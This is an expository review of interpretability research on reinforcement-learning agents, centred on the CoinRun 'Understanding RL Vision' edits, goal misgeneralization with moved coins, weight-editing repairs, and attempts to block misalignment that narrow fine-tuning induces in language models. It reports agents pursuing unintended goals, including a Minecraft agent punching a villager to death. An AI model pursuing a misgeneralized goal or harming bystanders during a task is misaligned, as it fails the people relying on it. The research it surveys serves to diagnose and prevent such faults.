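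Other tests of the idea have had mixed results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the method on the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. It reduced them modestly, but substantial bias remained in every model. Nadaf extracted the directions from a 14-billion-parameter language model before any harmful fine-tuning. Projecting them out during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped doing what the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, which was to give bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether the projection would leave a harmless skill intact.

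Nadaf also tried three weight edits after fine-tuning, and all failed. The one closest to the buzzsaw edit projected the directions out of weights that write to the model's internal state. When Nadaf injected the directions again, misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that deleting a concept is too drastic because the model may need it for legitimate purposes. They leave the concept in place and remove the part of each training update that would make the model rely on it more. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this eliminated misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. When Nadaf tried a related method, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without it. The choice of direction may explain the different results,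 since Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took theirs from the weight changes of an earlier fine-tuning run, while Nadaf's came from the activations of the original model.

Even a successful block may not last. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalized the model for strengthening 20 features that they had shown to control misalignment. Averaged over six subjects, misalignment fell by 93% and performance on the trained task by about 4%. Misalignment gradually returned with longer training, and their tests suggest that it now depended on other directions in the same layer or earlier ones. The buzzsaw edit had a similar problem, but the CoinRun network already had alternatives to the edited features, while this model developed them during training.

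Apart from Nadaf's three failed weight edits, all these methods intervene during training to prevent a fault, whereas Hilton and colleagues had asked about editing a network that already exists.

### Edits that repaired a network

The clearest positive answer so far comes from *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, November 2026), which studied a robot-control model with about 3.35 billion parameters in a simulator. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the robot usually picked up the cube and dropped it before reaching the bowl. The researchers replayed 21 of these early releases with the same images and different wordings. Renaming the cube changed nothing, but when they moved "in the bowl" next to "the cube", only one to three of the releases remained. The model had evidently applied "in the bowl" only to the banana.

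They then changed the weights so that the original wording would have the same internal effect as the clear one. For each layer they collected typical inputs under the original wording as the rows of a matrix K. A matrix V held the changes in output that the clear wording would have caused. The weight change was

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

where λ is a small constant that keeps the solution stable. This is roughly the smallest change for which KΔW ≈ V, and computing it takes no training. Where the CoinRun projection deletes a signal, this formula adds one that the network has already produced under another input.

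The edit raised successes from 27 to 106 on 128 new starting positions, fixing 81 attempts and breaking two. A random change of the same size did not help. The edit also improved two other tasks and did no detectable harm to the remaining 13. Its effect depended heavily on where it was made. In a separate comparison over 64 starts, the unedited model succeeded 5 times. The model succeeded 55 times with the edit in the part that processes the instruction, 20 times with the same edit in the part that generates movements, and never with it in the final output layer.

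Interpretability was only partly responsible for the fix, since the researchers found the fault by rewording the instruction and watching the robot. Edits for other kinds of failure did not help. One almost eliminated a mistaken grasp during stacking, but only raised the robot's completed attempts from 16 to 17 out of 32, because it still could not place the third cube precisely. Abbas and Seraj conclude that editing is worth trying when the network has been shown to do the right thing under some input, and that otherwise the network needs training.

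Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) made a smaller repair of the same kind in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*. They changed 65 rows of the table that turns words into numbers, and success on instructions containing the corresponding words rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. Outcomes in 430 other episodes did not change, as expected if their instructions contained none of the edited words.

It is less clear whether editing beats ordinary training. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared the two on the same corrections to language-model agents. Edits aimed at the computations behind the failures clearly outperformed fine-tuning in the Qwen family, but failed in the other families, where plain fine-tuning nearly always met every criterion. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) describes a benchmark by Ropinski and Kranz in which AI agents edit image classifiers on request.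 The edited networks' accuracy remains three to four points below the unedited network's.

The covered buzzsaw in CoinRun is a poor candidate for an edit under Abbas and Seraj's rule, because the network has no memory and must respond in the same way to two identical images, whether or not a buzzsaw is behind the enemy. An edit could at most make the agent more cautious around all enemies. The step down from the box is a better candidate if the box and the enemy were both in view. The edit would involve finding a similar image in which the agent waits or jumps, and copying that response into the weights.

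## What the analysis missed, and how the article is cited

In every level that Hilton and colleagues studied, the coin was at the far right, so an agent heading for the coin would have behaved identically to one heading for the end of the level. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) distinguished these two goals by moving the coin.

### Moving the coin

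Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level and took it only when they happened to bump into it.

The first version of the paper called this an objective robustness failure. A later version adopted the term goal misgeneralization, which also describes the maze agent that ignored the cheese. The agent was rewarded for taking the coin, but in the training levels a policy that does this well also does well at reaching the right-hand end, so the agent cannot learn from the reward which goal is intended. Once the coin moves, the two goals require different behaviour, and the agent behaves as if it had learned to reach the right-hand end.

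Success rates alone can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent took the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. But a script that only moved and jumped right took it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The agent's small lead could come entirely from its skill at avoiding hazards. In one replay, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind it.

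More varied training greatly reduces the fault. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The higher the share, the less often the agents skipped the coin and ran to the end. One reader of the published chart estimated that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third, but also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

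Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy that needs no further reward from the game. Their proprietary algorithm compared images from 50 altered levels with those from training and produced two guesses about what had earned the reward, one for each goal. A person chose between them by looking at a sample image for each, and the agent then trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen guess as its reward. The retrained agent took the coin in 71.70% of levels, about 16 percentage points more than the script. The original agent had beaten the script by fewer than 4 points. None of these remedies relied on analyzing the network's internal features.

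### The network from the article

Koch's team also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it behaved the same way, ignoring the coin and going right unless it ran into the coin by accident. Yet the article's public interface shows the coin as a good sign.

To understand the mismatch, the team applied the article's tools to levels with moved coins:

- The coin generally no longer had any positive attribution.
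- The single clear coin feature was gone. Several features now included coins, some of them mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called these results "somewhat inconclusive".
- Over one complete run, the value estimate may have reacted slightly to the coin. It rose far more when the end wall came into view.

Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but saw two problems with how the team had used the tools. First, they had mixed two versions of the game. The network was trained on the original CoinRun, but the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares in the corner, so the images were further from the network's training data than the team had realized. Second, they had used the altered levels both to choose the feature directions and to compute the attributions. The old coin direction might still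 have had some attribution, but too little for the method to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and keeping them fixed. If the coin's attribution still fell, the early layers might be detecting the coin less strongly, or the later layers might be giving the detection less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

These objections weaken the results about features, especially since the coin direction also responded to one of the missing squares. But they don't explain away the behaviour, because the team's own agents trained and played on the same version of the game and ignored the coin too.

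The later version of the paper by Koch and colleagues contains a cleaner test, which examines the value estimate directly, without using feature directions. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the estimate was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there. Instead, the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The value function had apparently learned to predict reward at the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

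### What attribution can say about a goal

The value function is a forecast, and in ordinary levels a visible coin is a sign that the agent is about to succeed. Positive attribution means that detecting the coin raised the forecast, but not that the agent would turn around to fetch one.

Attributions from ordinary levels also don't show what the coin would contribute without the wall. Suppose a network's output is F(c, w) = cw, where c is 1 if a coin is in view and w is 1 if the end wall is. At the end of an ordinary level the output is 1, and integrated gradients assigns 0.5 each to the coin and the wall. If the coin is in the middle of the level instead, c = 1 and w = 0, so the output and both attributions are 0. Someone who had seen only ordinary levels would have given the coin half the credit, although a coin by itself doesn't raise this network's output. Nobody has shown that the CoinRun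 network combines its detections in this way, but attributions from ordinary levels can't rule it out.

Attribution can also be applied to the policy, but it has another limitation there. If the policy prefers to move right whatever is on the screen, that preference is part of the baseline from which attributions are measured, so it is not attributed to any object. Koch and colleagues suspected roughly this kind of preference, since "move right" is a very simple rule to learn. A map of the policy's attributions could therefore look sensible but omit the agent's main habit.

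Hilton and colleagues noticed that coins and long walls always appear together, but they used this only to explain attributions with unexpected signs and did not ask whether the agent was heading for the coin or the wall. Their open questions include whether dataset examples can separate the causes of a behaviour from things that merely accompany them, and what researchers could gain by changing the environment to explore counterfactuals. Moving the coin away from the wall would be one such change.

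### Why others cite the article

Some researchers cite the article because they reused part of it. Koch's team borrowed the tools. Another project, on a small decision transformer (a network that chooses moves to match a requested total reward), used a simplified form of the attribution method and a viewer inspired by the CoinRun interface. The study of the Heist game reused the five-layer network but did not find the same tidy arrangement, so the small design evidently doesn't guarantee a separate channel for each kind of object. In two of the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, and the strength of the activation indicated which one the agent was after.

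Others treat the article as a model for further research. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, Neel Nanda put it in the lowest of four priority groups, describing it as an interesting application of existing techniques but saying it was "unclear how much it generalises/works". Nanda found the part about the amount and diversity of training data most interesting. The article was probably the best work of its kind on RL that Nanda knew of, though Nanda called this "a pretty low bar".

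Nanda was more positive in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what networks compute. Nanda wrote that the article "made significant progress interpreting an agent trained to play" CoinRun. Of these citations, this comes closest to calling the work useful, but the progress it describes is in understanding the agent, not in improving it. Nanda also cautioned that RL was not their speciality and that they knew the lead authors. In the same entry, Nanda asks whether someone could build on the article's techniques to predict the moved-coin failure. Predicting the failure would be a much stronger demonstration than explaining it afterwards.

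None of these works describes the weight edits as repairs. The article's summary may have encouraged that misreading, since it says that researchers can "analyze, diagnose and edit" RL models, which sounds like steps for fixing them. The section on editing makes clear that the edits were meant to validate the analysis.

"Understanding RL Vision" overstates how precise the edits were. Hilton and colleagues report "no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities", but blinding the network to left-moving enemies also raised deaths from right-moving ones, by far more than chance would explain. The claim holds only if avoiding right-moving enemies does not count as a separate ability.

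### Tests that critics have proposed

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, surveyed more than 200 works on the internals of neural networks and concluded that researchers often evaluate their methods poorly. In their view, a plausible explanation is only a hypothesis. It becomes useful when it leads to non-trivial predictions that prove correct, and even then it is valid only for the kind of data used in the test. They suggest making such predictions by designing an input that makes the network fail or by changing the network by hand to produce a specific effect.

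The CoinRun edits are a good example of the second, since the analysis correctly predicted their effects. The article has no comparable example of the first. Other researchers, who were looking for goal misgeneralization in general, exposed the agent's most serious fault with a level in which the coin had been moved. That result also illustrates the warning about data, because the coin's positive attribution did not carry over to the new levels.

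Räuker and colleagues also want methods to be judged on average or worst cases instead of the best ones. The article does less well by this standard, because its authors cherry-picked the three failures they explain in detail and do not report how many others they examined or how many they could not explain. They could have addressed this by taking a random sample of 50 failures and reporting the share that the interface explained.

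Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the survey, has since argued for tests based on tasks that engineers care about. Casper accepts three kinds of test: predicting how a network will handle interesting new inputs, guiding edits that control what it does, and replacing it with a simpler program that does the same job. Casper also argues that researchers should compare their tools with easier methods and not give interpretability extra credit for being difficult. Casper is particularly doubtful about attribution maps, arguing that people could learn the same things by checking how the network behaves on the same inputs.

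The edits fit Casper's second category in form, but making an agent run into buzzsaws has no practical engineering use. Hilton and colleagues also did not compare their approach with a simpler one. Because the feature directions lay close to single channels, someone could have switched off each of layer 2b's 32 channels in turn, let the agent play, and counted the deaths from each hazard. This would probably have found the buzzsaw channel without any attribution, although Hilton and colleagues write that the edits were "only made possible by our previous analysis". The simpler method would take much more computation in a large network or one whose channels match single features less closely, so the comparison depends partly on scale.

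The authors wanted explanations that are faithful to the network and cover all its essential features, and methods that take few resources and have some chance of working on larger networks. The edited agent kept some ability to avoid buzzsaws, which shows that their explanation had not covered everything. They also hoped that nobody would have to train networks differently to make them interpretable, but they had redesigned this one for that purpose.

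### A villager mistaken for a tree

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) cites the CoinRun article as evidence that interpretability techniques for vision often fail on RL agents. This later study examined VPT, a Minecraft-playing network with 250 million parameters, which makes it much larger than the CoinRun agent. VPT learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing and was then trained with RL to make a diamond pickaxe.

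VPT usually begins by chopping down a tree. Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and fenced it in with invisible blocks. In about 30% of attempts, the agent punched the villager to death, apparently because it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. They classify this as goal misgeneralization, although it may just be a recognition error.

The researchers knew that vision models often rely on misleading cues, guessed that leaves might be one, and built a scene to check. That test revealed the failure, and they analyzed the network's internals only afterwards. They recorded a 300-frame episode with the villager and, in each frame, switched off the 8,192 outputs of the network's attention heads one at a time. Switching off a single output had a noticeable effect only in frames where it was already uncertain whether the agent would attack.

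That certainty suggested blocking any attack unless the agent gave it a probability of at least 99%. In a preliminary trial, the agent left the villager alone and still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe. Then it got stuck trying to dig through grass and could not finish its task. The trial used only the agent's output probabilities, so even a complete success would have provided little evidence about the value of studying its internals.

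In both games, people found the failure by changing the scene and watching what happened. Whether this counts against interpretability depends partly on how the term is defined. Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process that describes a system's behaviour in terms people can understand, which would include the villager test. But their survey covers only methods that examine a network's internals, and no such method helped discover either failure.

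### The debate since 2025

The dispute has since moved to large language models, and prominent researchers disagree about how much to expect from interpretability. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of a "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability could succeed "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". He bases this hope on recent advances and considers the timing critical.

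Nanda has become less optimistic about reverse-engineering networks completely. In late 2025 the interpretability team Nanda leads at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from that goal and would instead choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods before complicated ones. This is close to what Casper had asked for. By these standards, the "significant progress interpreting an agent" that Nanda had earlier praised would no longer be enough by itself.

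Orgad and colleagues take a similar position in their 2026 paper on actionable interpretability, which judges an insight by whether it guides decisions outside the field. The CoinRun analysis clearly influenced decisions within the field, such as which network to study and what kind of viewer to build. An obvious decision outside the field would have been to put some coins elsewhere during training. The article's remark about coins and long walls gave a reason to do this, but an experiment with moved coins was needed to show that it was necessary.
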